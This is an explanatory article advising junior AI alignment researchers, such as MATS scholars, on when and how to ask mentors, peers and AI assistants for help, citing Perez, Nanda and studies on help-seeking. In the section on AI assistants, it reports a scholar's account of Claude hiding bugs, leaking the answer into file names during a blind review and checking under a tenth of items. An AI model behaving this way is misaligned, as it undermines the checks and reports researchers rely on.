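# Asking for help early as a junior alignment researcher

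## What Perez and Nanda advise

AI alignment researchers try to get AI systems to do what their developers and users intend, and to find out when they don't. Much of the work consists of running experiments on large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and using the results to decide what to run next. Newcomers mostly learn this by doing a project under a mentor, an experienced researcher who often works full-time at an AI company and supervises on the side.

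MATS, a nonprofit program, arranges many of these pairings. Its junior researchers are known as scholars, though MATS now calls them "fellows". According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* admissions page, the main program is 10 to 12 weeks of full-time research, and scholars who show strong potential can apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months. Scholar and mentor have a regular check-in of at least one hour a week, according to MATS's *Winter 2026*, and more frequent contact over Slack, a workplace chat service. Between check-ins, a research manager from the program follows the project and helps when it stalls. Some mentors also want a daily update, a short post on what the scholar did, what comes next and what is in the way.

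A blocker is anything that gets in the way of progress, such as a bug, a confusing result, missing access to a model, or doubt about what to do next. Blockers matter more in a short program than in a five-year doctorate. MATS set its autumn 2026 cohort at ten weeks, so a scholar who hits a bug just after one weekly check-in and doesn't mention it until the next has spent a tenth of the program on it.

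Ethan Perez and Neel Nanda have both written that junior researchers should raise blockers early. Perez is a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and often works with people outside the company. Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which tries to understand AI models by studying their internals, and has worked with about 60 scholars, according to his MATS mentor page. Perez treats asking for help as one of the habits that make a researcher fast, while Nanda focuses more on why people who know they should ask still don't.

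### Perez: asking as part of speed

In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (February 2024), Perez listed the criteria that his strong collaborators tend to meet, sorted into groups with a rough weight for each. Several groups include asking for help, and several include working independently.

| Group of criteria | Weight | On asking and openness | On independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementation speed | 45% | Noticing slow progress and asking for help "quickly and shamelessly" | |
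| Getting things to work | 25% | | Choosing good next steps between weekly meetings; finding out why something fails and fixing it |
| Day-to-day direction | 10% | Asking quickly when unsure of the next step, or of whether the question is important | Staying on track with an hour's meeting a week plus Slack messages |
| High-level direction | 10% | Noticing that the team is lost, then writing a document or calling a meeting to sort it out | Trying out a project idea without asking first, and showing a prototype |
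| Communicating clearly | 5% | | |
| Other | 5% | Being open about problems | Taking the initiative to improve things |

Perez attributes 45% of success to a group of five criteria, one of which is asking for help. The other four are implementing a well-defined idea quickly, running many experiments, designing the smallest experiment that can test an idea, and knowing when clean code is worth the time it takes. Perez does not divide the weight among the five. An even split would give asking for help 9 points, plus 2 from the day-to-day group, but these figures are not his estimates.

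Perez puts asking for help under speed, though it could also have gone under being a good teammate or communication. The pace he describes is demanding. A scholar and mentor agree on an idea one day, and the scholar reports the next day whether it worked. He also wants most experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a scholar can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and have the next one ready by night. At that pace, a scholar loses a full round of results for every day spent on a bug that a colleague would have recognised.

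For someone on a first project whose question he has already defined, Perez counts execution more heavily and direction-setting less, which gives more weight to the group of criteria that includes the "shamelessly" line. He calls some of the criteria a very high bar and says he began to meet them only after five years of research. About six months in, he was "actively bad" at some things on the list, including implementation speed, so he would see a slow scholar who asks for help as roughly where he once was. He thinks most people can get to a good level in 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

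The criteria describe what Perez has seen in people he worked with. He doesn't compare scholars who asked for help early with scholars who didn't. He also limits the list to highly experimental work on language models and explicitly excludes interpretability, which is Nanda's field.

Two of Perez's wishes in the table are in tension. He wants scholars to ask questions without shame, but he also wants to be able to skip a week's conversation with them and still endorse every decision they made that week. He expects the best scholars to propose better next steps than his own, because they have spent more time with the results. A nervous scholar could read this as a warning that each question makes them look less independent.

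The word "noticing", which begins both lines on asking for help quickly, probably explains how that advice fits with independence. Perez leaves the scholar to choose experiments and investigate failures alone while that is going well, but wants them to notice when progress slows or the next step becomes unclear. On this reading, independence includes monitoring one's own pace. A scholar who debugs alone for three days without noticing how long it has taken has failed both to work independently and to ask for help quickly.

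### Nanda: why people wait

In *Post 40*, a personal blog entry on asking for help, Nanda begins by admitting that he is very bad at it. The entry dates from late December 2020, before he mentored MATS scholars. According to *About Neel Nanda*, he finished a mathematics degree at Cambridge in 2020 and spent the following year on internships at AI safety groups, including DeepMind. So he was writing as a junior. The entry is about asking for help in life generally, including favours from friends, emotional support and career advice as well as help with work.

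He writes that part of him believes he can do everything alone and that asking is weakness. Another part would accept any inconvenience to himself rather than impose on someone else. He fears that his question will look dumb, especially to someone of high status. At work, he is reluctant to tell his mentor when he is confused, "even though that's the entire point of having a mentor".

He argues against the feeling by considering the total value to both people. In his view, people should ask whenever it helps the asker more than it burdens the helper, counting both people's time equally, and he thinks anyone would prefer a world in which everybody did so. He misjudges this himself, because spending an hour of his own time feels easier than asking for five minutes of somebody else's. If five minutes of a mentor's attention would really save a scholar an hour, working on alone makes sense only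 when the mentor's time is worth more than twelve times the scholar's. That may be true of some mentors, but scholars who stay silent usually haven't made this comparison and are acting on their discomfort.

The ratio slightly overstates the benefit of asking, because it leaves out the minutes it takes to write a good question, the mentor's lost concentration, and whatever the scholar would have learned in that hour. It also holds only if the mentor has the answer.

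Nanda gives reasons to expect that another person can often help. Someone who already knows a thing can explain it with almost no effort, while someone without the background may search for a long time, especially if the knowledge is technical or unwritten. An outsider can see a flaw that the person working on the problem no longer notices. Ideas also come easily at first and then run out, so the first five minutes of thought from several people are worth more than another long stretch from one. All of these reasons apply to research blockers. His other arguments, that advice on big decisions can change a whole career and that many people enjoy being useful, suit career advice better than a crashed training run.

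For anyone who still can't decide, he suggests imagining a friend in the same position who asks what to do. What to tell the friend is often immediately obvious.

Nanda finds it very easy to put off asking a mentor for help. He feels that he must try everything first and "wait until I am completely stuck", since otherwise he would be wasting the mentor's time, and that he needs some progress to show before he can ask for another meeting. He considers this backwards. Talking can be most useful when he is confused and getting nowhere, because the aim is to learn how to move faster next time as well as to solve the current problem. He thinks "I am stuck, what should I do?" is a perfectly good question to bring to a mentor. He also recommends arranging regular meetings, which makes sense because, as he observes, asking never feels urgent and so can be put off indefinitely.

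Nanda bases this on his own introspection and remarks that many of his friends seem to have the same trouble. He describes the posts on his blog as deliberately rough first drafts with much of the nuance cut. The advice is meant for people who tend towards insecurity and fear being a burden. He acknowledges that some people ask for too much help, and he tells readers whom others often find annoying that the post is not for them. The rest of the post is largely about how to be easy and pleasant to help, which he treats as a better outlet for the anxiety than silence.

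### What they have told scholars since

Nanda, by then advising junior researchers himself, gives asking for help a single line in his September 2025 guide to becoming an interpretability researcher. Under productivity, which he counts among the key mindsets of research, he tells readers to "know when to ask for help" and to have people around who can get them unblocked. The line is short partly because he wrote most of the guide for people without a mentor. He lists it alongside avoiding bugs and managing time, so five years after the blog post he classed asking much as Perez did, as one of the things that make a researcher fast. He adds that the best researchers he has worked with get more than twice as much done as the merely good ones.

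In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, a call for applicants to his MATS group, Nanda separates day-to-day coding and execution from "research taste", the judgment needed to choose a problem, design a clean experiment or abandon a dead end. Taste takes a long time to acquire, because feedback on such decisions is poor, but very little time to use. A mentor may need only a moment to see that a direction is hopeless, while a scholar could spend weeks reaching the same conclusion.

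In the same text, Nanda cautions that each pair of scholars gets a 90-minute weekly check-in and some support over Slack, and that past scholars have told him he expects people to work independently and can be blunt. Like Perez, he wants people who ask questions early but can otherwise manage without him.

Perez's later guidance is mostly about tools. John Hughes, who had been a scholar under Perez in 2023, and Perez wrote *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* in January 2025 for new researchers, such as those starting MATS. They advise readers to communicate plans frequently, because much of research speed comes from choosing the right next experiment, and other people's feedback improves that choice. Sharing a plan before anything has gone wrong also prevents some blockers.

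### What other mentors saw

Some evidence suggests that Perez and Nanda are not unusual in wanting to hear from people. During the winter 2022–23 cohort, a contractor for MATS interviewed seven current and former mentors about the summer and autumn cohorts of 2022. The contractor asked open questions about who the mentors' most promising scholars were, what made them stand out, and what the others were missing.

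The mentors reported that many scholars wasted a lot of time trying to figure things out on their own. When their most promising scholars got stuck, they read related work, emailed people, found a relevant online forum, or went to other scholars and to researchers working nearby in Berkeley. The mentors noted that this saved them time, since much of the help came from other people. Many scholars, by contrast, rarely talked to others in the program.

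The interviewer was surprised by how often mentors brought up social skills, mental health and motivation, frequently among the first three things they named. The interviewer, a former doctoral student in clinical psychology, wondered whether leading questions had prompted these answers, but mentors also gave them in reply to very open questions. When asked what they lacked, junior people tended to say that they were not smart enough or had no PhD.

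The write-up draws on only seven interviews and does not record how many of the seven made each point. The mentors were also looking back at people they had already judged promising. Able scholars may find it easier to ask for help because they know what to ask and worry less about their reputation, so asking may be partly a sign of ability rather than a cause of success. But the complaint about scholars wasting time alone doesn't depend on whether asking causes success. It is a direct observation by people who saw the work, and it agrees with what Nanda had written about himself two years earlier.

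### Hours, not days

"Ask within hours, not days" is a fair summary of Perez and Nanda's advice, though neither used those words. Perez writes "quickly" in his 2024 list without giving a time limit, and Nanda's 2020 post sets no deadline either. Nanda's 2025 guide has limits in hours and days, but they are for deciding when to change approach, not when to ask for help.

The hours are based on the pace of the work. If a good scholar has a result the day after agreeing on an idea, a two-day blocker has lasted longer than a whole experiment. This reasoning applies less well to work that moves at a different speed. When Nanda passed the workflow tips on to his own mentees, he said that interpretability experiments often take minutes or even seconds, which would be a reason to ask sooner. Waiting longer would make sense on a project that needs a week to build its first dataset.

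Other teachers do set a time limit, such as Andrew Heiss's 30-minute rule for students in a course that involves programming. In *The 30-minute rule and how to ask for help*, Heiss (2025) tells anyone stuck for longer than that to stop, take a break and ask somewhere. He has in mind errors like missing commas and misspelled words, which can hold up the person who made them for a long time but which someone else may catch at once. Some research blockers are like that, but others are results that nobody understands yet, and half an hour would be far too little time to work on those alone.

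## When to stop working alone, and whom to ask

For a research blocker, whether the scholar is still learning anything is a better signal of when to ask for help than elapsed time by itself. An afternoon without a working result can be well spent if it rules out a wrong explanation. Nanda's 2025 guide gives rough limits for how long to go without learning.

### Notice, brainstorm, check, then ask

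Researchers first have to notice that they are stuck, which is hard because someone deep in a bug always has one more thing to try. Nanda recommends setting a timer for every hour or two to check whether the work is getting anywhere. He thinks a researcher who has gone five hours without learning anything new should probably try a different approach, and after two days should seriously consider switching to a different research direction. For the practice projects of one to five days that he recommends to beginners, he allows only two hours per approach.

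Treating these limits as a cue to ask a question, as well as to change approach, is an inference, but it seems fairly safe for scholars, who have somebody to ask. A scholar who changes approach has to pick the next one, and a mentor can often pick better. Asking also takes less time than changing approach. It would be a waste to abandon a good method after five hours because of a bug that a colleague could have spotted, so a scholar should usually ask before reaching that limit.

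If the timer goes off and there has been no progress, the next step is to brainstorm for five minutes. Nanda suggests listing everything that could be causing the puzzling result or, for someone who has no idea what to do next, everything they are curious about. A list with only one favourite explanation is too short because, as he warns, the most likely explanation for a mysterious result is usually one that nobody has thought of yet.

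The next checks take minutes. For experiments on language models, they include reading the model's raw answers instead of only the average score, changing the prompt, and running the same code on a smaller model or less data. Nanda also recommends comparing a model's score with the published one. Open models use different conversation formats, and the wrong one may lower performance only slightly while corrupting the results, so a scholar could spend days looking for the fault elsewhere.

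If the checks turn up nothing, it is time to ask someone. The brainstorm and the checks should rarely take more than half an hour in total, and the notes from both can go straight into the question.

### How much time an answer has to save

Whether to ask a mentor at that point depends on how much longer the scholar would otherwise be stuck and how much the mentor's time is worth. The following example uses assumed figures.

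Suppose the scholar needs 20 minutes to write the question and the mentor needs 25 minutes to answer it, including the time lost in switching attention to the problem and back. If the mentor's hour is worth five of the scholar's, those 25 minutes count as 125, and the exchange uses the equivalent of 145 minutes of the scholar's time. Asking is then worthwhile once the scholar expects to be stuck for more than about 2 hours 25 minutes longer. If the mentor's hour is worth twenty of the scholar's, the break-even point rises to about 8 hours 40 minutes, a full working day.

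A peer's hour is worth roughly as much as the scholar's own, so asking a peer is worthwhile after only 45 minutes. At twenty to one, that is a strong reason to try a peer first. The scholar can send the same written question to both people, so doing so risks only 25 minutes of the peer's time. On these figures, trying the peer first is worthwhile if the peer has better than a one in twenty chance of solving the problem. At five to one, the chance would need to be better than one in five.

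If the mentor has only a 50% chance of knowing the answer, the break-even time doubles, to nearly five hours at a five-to-one ratio.

The expected remaining time is the hardest number to estimate, since most people who could predict when they would find a bug would already have found it. A crude guess is that it will be about as long as the time already spent. By that rule, a scholar whose mentor's time is worth five times their own should write to the mentor after about two and a half hours, which falls between Nanda's first look at the timer and his five-hour limit.

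Scholars don't know what their mentor's time is worth either, but they can ask. *Tips for Success as a New Researcher*, an undated guide on a personal website, tells newcomers to ask their mentor how long to try alone before getting in touch, and says the answer might be 20 minutes for some mentors. That is far below all the figures above, which suggests that some mentors either expect to answer in much less than 25 minutes or value their own time less than their scholars value it.

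The example so far assumes an instant reply, which a mentor with a full-time job can rarely give. A scholar who attended MATS from January to March 2026 described mentors as unavailable by default, with patches of free time for answering questions on Slack. Someone who waits until the break-even point to ask, and then waits half a day for the answer, loses that half day too. Slow replies are therefore a reason to post early and keep working in the meantime, on the same problem or another part of the project. A scholar who solves the problem first can post a one-line note so that the mentor doesn't spend time answering.

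### Which blocker goes to whom

Helpers differ in what they know as well as in what their time costs. As a default, a scholar might divide the questions like this:

| Blocker | Ask first | Ask next |
|---|---|---|
| Error message or crash | AI assistant | Peer who uses the same tools |
| Code runs but the numbers look wrong | Peer, with the code open | Mentor |
| Missing access, too little computing power, or a plan that has slipped | Research manager | Mentor |
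| Doubt about whether the experiment answers the question | Mentor | Peers, while waiting |
| Whether to drop the direction | Mentor | Research manager |

The most important distinction is between a code bug and a doubt about the experiment. Suppose a scholar is building a lie detector for a language model, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether a statement is true. If the code crashes because two arrays have different sizes, the scholar can take advice from anyone, because running the code again will show whether the advice worked.

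A week later the classifier is 95% accurate, but the scholar realises that most of the true statements in the data are about geography and most of the false ones are about medicine. The classifier may have learned to tell the topics apart and nothing about lying. Because the code runs and the accuracy looks good, the scholar could go on for weeks feeling that they were learning something every day. A timer based on whether the scholar is still learning won't catch this problem. The scholar should take the doubt to the mentor as soon as it arises.

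Sometimes a researcher has no doubts that would prompt them to ask for help. The MATS scholar from early 2026 presented results to two mentors every Thursday and found it "a little soul-crushing" to discover that a full day had gone into something doomed from the start. That is a reason to send a mentor a few lines about an experiment before running it, which fits Hughes and Perez's advice to share plans often.

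Research taste is also slow to develop through feedback, which is another reason to save the mentor for such questions. A scholar can practise writing and debugging experiments alone, because the results come within minutes or hours. Nanda estimates that it takes weeks to learn whether continuing with a direction was the right decision, and months to learn whether a research idea was a good choice. In a ten-week program a scholar can try either only a few times, and will learn more from watching how a mentor decides. Nanda adds that scholars know so much more than their mentor about their specific problem that they can sometimes make better decisions than even a very senior researcher. A mentor's suggestion about a detail of the code deserves less deference than one about the direction.

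Peers are better than mentors at some things. Someone in the same cohort may have had trouble with the same software library last week. Peers also hear what other groups are doing. The same MATS scholar learned from others at dinner that people elsewhere were already pursuing two of the scholar's ideas, and thought that finding out had prevented two dead ends.

### AI assistants as the first place to ask

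Asking an AI assistant a question takes the scholar a minute or two and takes no one else's time. It also avoids the risk of looking dumb in front of someone, which was one of Nanda's fears in 2020. There is little reason to start anywhere else with an error message.

Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025 and interviewed 53 of them. More than half used Claude for debugging every day, and people now asked Claude first about things they used to ask colleagues. One employee estimated that they took 80 to 90% of their questions to Claude, but said they also asked far more questions than before. Another said they depended on their team 80% less, but that the remaining 20% was crucial.

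Staff gave mixed reports on whether they talk to each other less. About half said collaboration in their team hadn't changed, while others said they now worked more with Claude than with any colleague. One senior engineer was sad that junior people came with questions less often, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. The results could look too positive because the survey wasn't anonymous, the respondents work for the company that makes Claude, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to take part. Easy questions also show mentors what a scholar has misunderstood, so mentors lose that information when the questions stop.

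Assistants are less dependable at judging whether an experiment is sound. The MATS scholar from early 2026 used Claude for all coding and recommended it, but found it "really sneaky about hiding bugs" and bad at finding fairly simple flaws in an experimental setup. When the scholar asked for a blind review, in which a second copy of Claude had to guess what behaviour a dataset showed, Claude would often put the name of the behaviour in the file name. On repetitive jobs, such as checking 150 responses, it often looked at fewer than a tenth of the items. When the scholar tried to run four substantial experiments at once with Claude, all had critical logical flaws, because the scholar couldn't keep enough of each in mind to supervise the work. This is one person's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7. Newer models have since replaced them and may not have some of these faults.

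To avoid flattery from a model, Nanda suggests presenting the work as someone else's and asking for brutal criticism. He also suggests having a different model check the first one's answer. Both take little effort, but neither replaces reading the data, and junior researchers should still take doubts about the experiment to their mentor.

### Does getting stuck teach more?

All of this treats time spent stuck as a loss. Many teachers would object that people learn to get unstuck by being stuck, and that a scholar who gets the answer within an hour will be just as helpless next time. Nanda has some sympathy with this objection, since he considers feeling stuck largely a matter of skill and warns beginners against switching projects so often that they never learn to get unstuck.

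There is experimental evidence that the objection is partly right about AI help. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks in Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half had an assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes and then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could be due to chance. The difference in scores was largest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone.

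How participants used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Seven asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors. They averaged 65%, almost as high as the group without AI, and took 22 minutes. Four others kept asking it to debug or check their code, and they had the lowest average score, 24%, and the longest average time, 31 minutes. These groups are tiny, and participants chose how to work, so the differences may partly reflect who they were. Still, the results suggest that it is better to ask an assistant why something fails and then write the fix oneself, and to turn to a person after two or three of the assistant's fixes have failed, since another attempt may bring neither a solution nor any understanding.

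The trial can't show how early to ask a mentor, because nobody in it had human help, the quiz came straight after the tasks, and participants struggled for less than 35 minutes. Four of the 26 people without AI didn't finish the second task in time, while everyone with AI did.

Education researchers have spent longer studying the value of struggle, under the name of productive failure, a method in which students attempt a problem before anyone has taught them how to solve it. *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021) describes for general readers a meta-analysis published that year by Manu Kapur, who developed the method, and Tanmay Sinha, both then at ETH Zurich. The meta-analysis pooled 53 studies with 166 comparisons between students who tried problems first and students who had the lesson first.

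Students who tried problems before the lesson understood the concepts better, and applied them better to new problems, than students who had the lesson first. The advantage was 0.36 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51), which means an average student who tried first would score above roughly 64% of those who had the lesson first. The order made no difference to how well students carried out a known procedure.

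Research scholars differ greatly from most of these students. Nearly three quarters of the comparisons involved mathematics or physics, and very few involved professionals. About half compared whole classes, which could also differ in other ways, such as having different teachers. *Problem‑solving before instruction for learning linear algebra in university mathematics* (2025) reports that the evidence for the method comes mainly from secondary schools and that university teaching makes it harder to apply. The method is still new in computing education, according to a 2025 paper on introductory Python by Suriyaarachchi, Denny and Nanayakkara, which the blog post *productive failure* discusses.

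But even at face value, the meta-analysis doesn't support struggling alone for days. Both groups got the lesson, one before the attempt and the other after it. For a scholar, the equivalent of trying first is making a real attempt and then asking. Accepting a hint during the attempt probably does little harm. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), an ETH Zurich working paper covering 118 comparisons, found no significant difference in learning between students who had support during their first attempt and students who had none.

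Sinha and Kapur found one exception that is relevant to doubts about an experiment. Students learning general skills, such as changing one variable at a time, did slightly better when they had the lesson first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that such tasks give little feedback about which attempts have failed, so students don't find out what they are missing. The scholar with the lie detector is in the same position and would probably learn little from more hours alone.

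A scholar with an ordinary bug or a puzzling result should work alone long enough to form an explanation or two and see them fail. Half an hour to two hours will often be enough, though none of these studies tested a time limit for research. Sinha and Kapur found larger benefits when the teacher built the lesson on the students' own solutions, which is a reason to show the mentor the failed attempts as well as the problem. Nanda also recommends writing down, before each meeting, what the mentor will probably say. If the guess is wrong, the scholar can ask why. But a scholar should report an expired password or a missing permission at once.

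## What a request costs the mentor, and how to write it

Experiments suggest that people overestimate how much of a burden they will be and how dumb they will look when they ask for help, the two fears Nanda described, though most of the evidence concerns small favors between strangers. Helping does burden the helper, and economists have measured this among software engineers. A scholar can reduce the burden by writing a better message.

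### The cost that askers expect

In *If you need help, just ask*, Flynn and Lake (2008) sent participants to ask strangers on a campus for favors, such as lending a phone, filling in a questionnaire or walking with them at least two blocks towards the gym. Participants' estimates of how many strangers they would have to approach, made beforehand, were about 50% too high, according to Rigoglioso (2008), who described the experiments for Stanford's business school. Someone who expected to approach 15 people needed only about 10. Charity fundraisers also overestimated how many people they would have to ask for donations.

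The participants also misjudged how to ask. Those who needed help thought a meaningful look would work better than a direct question, but potential helpers said they were much more likely to respond to the question. Written requests may be different. *Ask in Person* (Roghanizad and Bohns, 2017) found that people who email strangers overestimate how many will agree, so silence on Slack doesn't necessarily mean a scholar's mentor is annoyed.

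Mentors have already agreed to help, so scholars worry more about how the mentor will feel. In six experiments with 2,118 people, *Surprisingly Happy to Have Helped* (Zhao and Epley, 2022) compared what askers expected with what helpers reported. In one, visitors to a botanical garden could get a free instant photo by asking a stranger to take it. In another, pairs of strangers in a laboratory counted letters in printed articles for a $1 bonus, and one person in each pair had too many pages to finish without the other's help. The table shows how inconvenienced helpers felt on a 0 to 10 scale.

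| Request | Askers expected | Helpers reported |
|---|---|---|
| Stranger takes a photo | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Friend, partner or relative takes a photo | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Stranger helps with the counting task | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| Remembered requests from everyday life | 2.9 | 2.3 |

The fear persisted even though the on-screen instructions suggested what to say, and in six of the 107 laboratory pairs the person with too many pages never asked. Those who did get help still overestimated the inconvenience afterwards, putting it at 3.0.

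The last row is probably the most relevant to a scholar and the least reassuring. Participants described a real occasion when they had asked for help or given it, mostly involving friends, family or colleagues. The gap was small enough to be due to chance. The comparison is rough because askers and helpers were remembering different events, but people may judge the burden fairly well when they know the helper and the favor is real. The laboratory helpers also had spare time, which few mentors have, because the experimenters had given them less work than they could finish. Zhao and Epley limit their conclusions to simple requests that are easy to fulfil.

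Psychologists disagree about why helpers say yes. Flynn and Lake think refusing is awkward and that askers overlook this. If awkwardness were the main reason, a scholar could learn little from a mentor's yes about whether the mentor minded. Zhao and Epley found little support for that explanation. In the first photo experiment, 74% of askers thought social pressure would be part of the stranger's motive, but only 2% of the strangers said it had been. But people may prefer to describe themselves as kind, even in an anonymous survey.

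*Smart People Ask for (My) Advice* (Brooks, Gino and Schweitzer, 2015) found that people rate those who seek advice as more competent than those who don't, which is some reassurance for a junior researcher who fears that asking will make them look incompetent. In one of the experiments, described in Florida Tech's *Seek Advice!*, 170 people each did a brainteaser and believed they had an anonymous partner in the room. The partner was really a computer program, and half of the messages it sent included a request for advice. People who received the request rated their partner as more competent.

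The effect of asking for advice depends on whom one asks. Government Executive (2015) reports that people thought less of someone who sought their advice on a topic they knew nothing about. Brooks told Entrepreneur that asking works best when the task is hard and the adviser feels like an expert, and that even easy questions did no harm. These findings favor a scholar who brings a research question to a mentor. But the study's participants knew almost nothing else about their partner, whereas a mentor can also judge a scholar by weeks of code and results.

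An independent replication would also be useful because Data Colada, a blog that scrutinises published research, has reported evidence of data tampering in four other papers that Gino co-authored. Journals have since retracted those papers. This doesn't show that anything is wrong with the advice experiments.

None of these experiments tested what happens when someone asks the same supervisor for help every few days. The closest evidence comes from *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, where Perez invites collaborators to book meetings liberally and promises to tell them if they book too many. He writes that this has "basically never happened" and that the usual problem is too few meetings. One of his fellows agreed in a comment, adding that collaborators also underrate how useful it is to tell him more than seems necessary. Perez may be unusually welcoming, so a scholar with a different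 mentor should ask what that mentor prefers.

A mentor who hears nothing for a week can also wrongly conclude that all is well. Bohns and Flynn (2010), in *Why didn't you just ask?*, found that people in a position to help underestimate how much discomfort keeps others from asking. Flynn told Rigoglioso that an open-door policy does little unless the person offering it actively encourages people to use it.

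### The cost that mentors bear

*The Power of Proximity to Coworkers* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2023; revised June 2026 with data to 2024) studied software engineers at a large online retailer. Before the pandemic, some teams sat together, while others were split between two buildings a ten-minute walk apart. Engineers who sat with their whole team received more comments on their code from colleagues. The difference shrank when the offices closed in 2020, as it should have if sitting together was the cause. Engineers who had sat with their team lost 18.3% of their feedback relative to the others, or about 1.5 comments per code change.

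Juniors had gained the most from sitting together. After the firm told staff to return to the office three days a week, recent hires on teams based in one place were 2.7 percentage points less likely to introduce a serious bug than recent hires on scattered teams. This is a large effect, since such bugs occurred in only 3.5% of all code changes. Some of the benefit lasted during the closures, when everyone worked at home but engineers who had previously sat with their team still wrote better code than those who hadn't.

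Giving this help reduced senior engineers' own output. Before the closures, those who sat with their team made 0.76 fewer changes a month to the firm's main code than those on split teams, when the average engineer made about two. The difference disappeared when the offices closed. When staff returned three days a week, engineers on teams in one place again made fewer changes (11.7% fewer across all the firm's code), and the experienced ones accounted for the drop. One senior engineer called the results "a punch in the gut". She had felt more productive at home and had worried that this was because she was mentoring less.

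The loss can't be converted into minutes per question, because engineers who sit together also chat and give unrequested advice. But about half of the extra feedback came through back-and-forth after the first review, much of it follow-up questions, so questions probably caused a substantial part of the loss. A mentor with their own research to do is in much the same position as the senior engineers.

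A question can also take more of a mentor's time than the scholar intended. Newark, Bohns and Flynn (2016), in *A Helping Hand is Hard at Work*, found in four studies that helpers put in more effort than askers expect. In one, participants on a campus asked strangers to answer trivia questions on a tablet, and the strangers did more than the participants had predicted. Newark and his co-authors attribute the extra effort to the guilt helpers would feel if they did too little. A scholar who asks a mentor to "take a quick look" may therefore get an hour's work, and should say when a yes or no would be enough.

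Mentors spend some of their time remembering what the project is. Benjamin (2021), in *How to have productive meetings with busy mentors*, advises graduate students to begin with basic facts their mentor already knows, because switching between projects takes effort and very busy mentors may have forgotten them. Perez says he often forgets the details of an experiment between conversations about it. The scholar can supply those details in a few sentences.

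### A vague message and a better one

Suppose a scholar is fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to stop it from agreeing with users who are wrong. The training makes no difference to the test results, and the scholar writes:

> Hey, sorry to bother you! The fine-tuning isn't really working and the numbers look weird. I've tried a bunch of things. Any ideas?

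The mentor can't answer this without first finding out which numbers look weird and what the scholar has tried. Perez warns that one or two missing details are often enough to make a result impossible to interpret, and that another 12 hours or more may pass before he sees the clarification. Two rounds of that would cost the scholar a full day. A better version might be:

> Should I test on opinions before I build new training data? A yes or no is enough. We want to know if fine-tuning can stop the model from agreeing with users who are wrong. I trained the 8-billion-parameter model on 2,000 chats where the assistant politely disagrees with a user's opinion. Then I tested it on 300 false factual claims, with the same prompt as last week. I expected it to agree with under 40% of the claims, but it agreed with 61%, compared with 62% before training. A second training run gave the same result.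 I read 30 answers and the scoring looks right. I suspect the model only learned to disagree about opinions. I could (1) test on 300 new opinions, which would take an hour, (2) add factual claims to the training data, which would take a day, or (3) drop the idea. I'd try them in that order, and I'll start 1 at 2 pm unless you object. The plot and ten sample answers are in the linked doc.

Each addition saves the mentor or the scholar some work:

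| Part of the request | What it saves |
|---|---|
| The exact question | Working out what the scholar wants, and writing a long reply when one word would do |
| The goal | Trying to remember what the project is about |
| What the scholar ran | A round of questions about the model, data and prompt |
| Expected and observed results | Guessing what "weird" means and how bad it is |
| What the scholar has tried | Suggestions that the scholar has already ruled out |
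| The scholar's best guess | Starting the diagnosis from nothing |
| Urgency | Interrupting other work to answer, and leaving the scholar idle until then |

The list of options makes the message much easier to answer. Perez asks scholars to bring proposed next steps even when they are unsure of them, because other people find it easier to rank a list than to invent one. In the example, the mentor only has to notice if the order is wrong. The one-hour test is also the best way to check the scholar's guess. If the model disagrees with new opinions but still accepts false facts, what it learned doesn't carry over to facts.

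The best guess also shows the mentor how the scholar is thinking. A mentor who knows that the 2,000 chats all came from the same template might see at once that the model has learned to recognise the template. The scholar would then get past the blocker and learn something about designing training data.

Some questions don't need all seven parts, and one line is enough to ask for a missing permission. A scholar who has no best guess should say so and send the message anyway.

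### Easy to answer and easy to refuse

Nanda said on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that he will often answer an email if he can do so within a minute, but that anything longer has to meet a high bar. He was talking about emails from strangers, and his scholars can presumably expect more, but a question that takes a minute to answer is still a good target between meetings. For longer matters, he likes a one-paragraph summary with a link to a document, so that he can decide whether to read on. He also suggests writing to more junior people, such as a paper's first author instead of its famous last author, because they are more likely to have time.

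In his 2020 post on asking for help, Nanda tells readers to do their homework, by which he means finding any answers and context they can easily get themselves. The word "easily" is important, because a scholar who spends a day preparing a question to save ten minutes of a mentor's time has again misjudged the tradeoff.

He also recommends giving people a way to decline, such as "no worries if you're too busy", along with a deadline and an honest statement of how much the request matters. The offer has to be sincere, because if a no will hurt the scholar, the phrase only puts more pressure on the mentor. Nanda finds it harder to refuse someone who seems very insecure about bothering him, so repeated apologies add to the burden they are meant to reduce. The vague message above opens with an apology and doesn't help the mentor decide whether to reply.

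Flynn and Lake found that direct requests work best, partly because they are awkward to refuse. A scholar can still ask directly and leave the mentor free to refuse, by asking plainly for one specific thing and saying what will happen if the mentor can't help, such as "If you don't have time today, I'll ask Priya."

An unanswered request usually needs a follow-up. Nanda thinks that busy people who don't reply have most likely forgotten, and that it's fine to remind them. Perez says he misses some messages and may take one to seven days to answer others. He wants collaborators to book a call if he isn't responsive enough.

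It is worth telling the mentor afterwards what the answer changed. Nanda finds thanks more satisfying when they include such details. Zhao and Epley found that helpers underestimate how grateful askers feel, so a mentor may not know that a two-line reply saved the asker two days. Following up also lets the mentor find out whether the advice was right.

### Asking too often

Some scholars have the opposite problem and ask too much, and Nanda suggests considering whether to reverse any advice you get. He treats other people's annoyance as the sign of this, but it is hard to rely on. Polite mentors hide their annoyance, and the photo and laboratory experiments suggest that anxious scholars will see it where there is none. What a mentor says outright is better evidence than a short reply or a tired face. Nanda sometimes asks people whether helping him was a good use of their time, but only if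 he trusts them to be honest.

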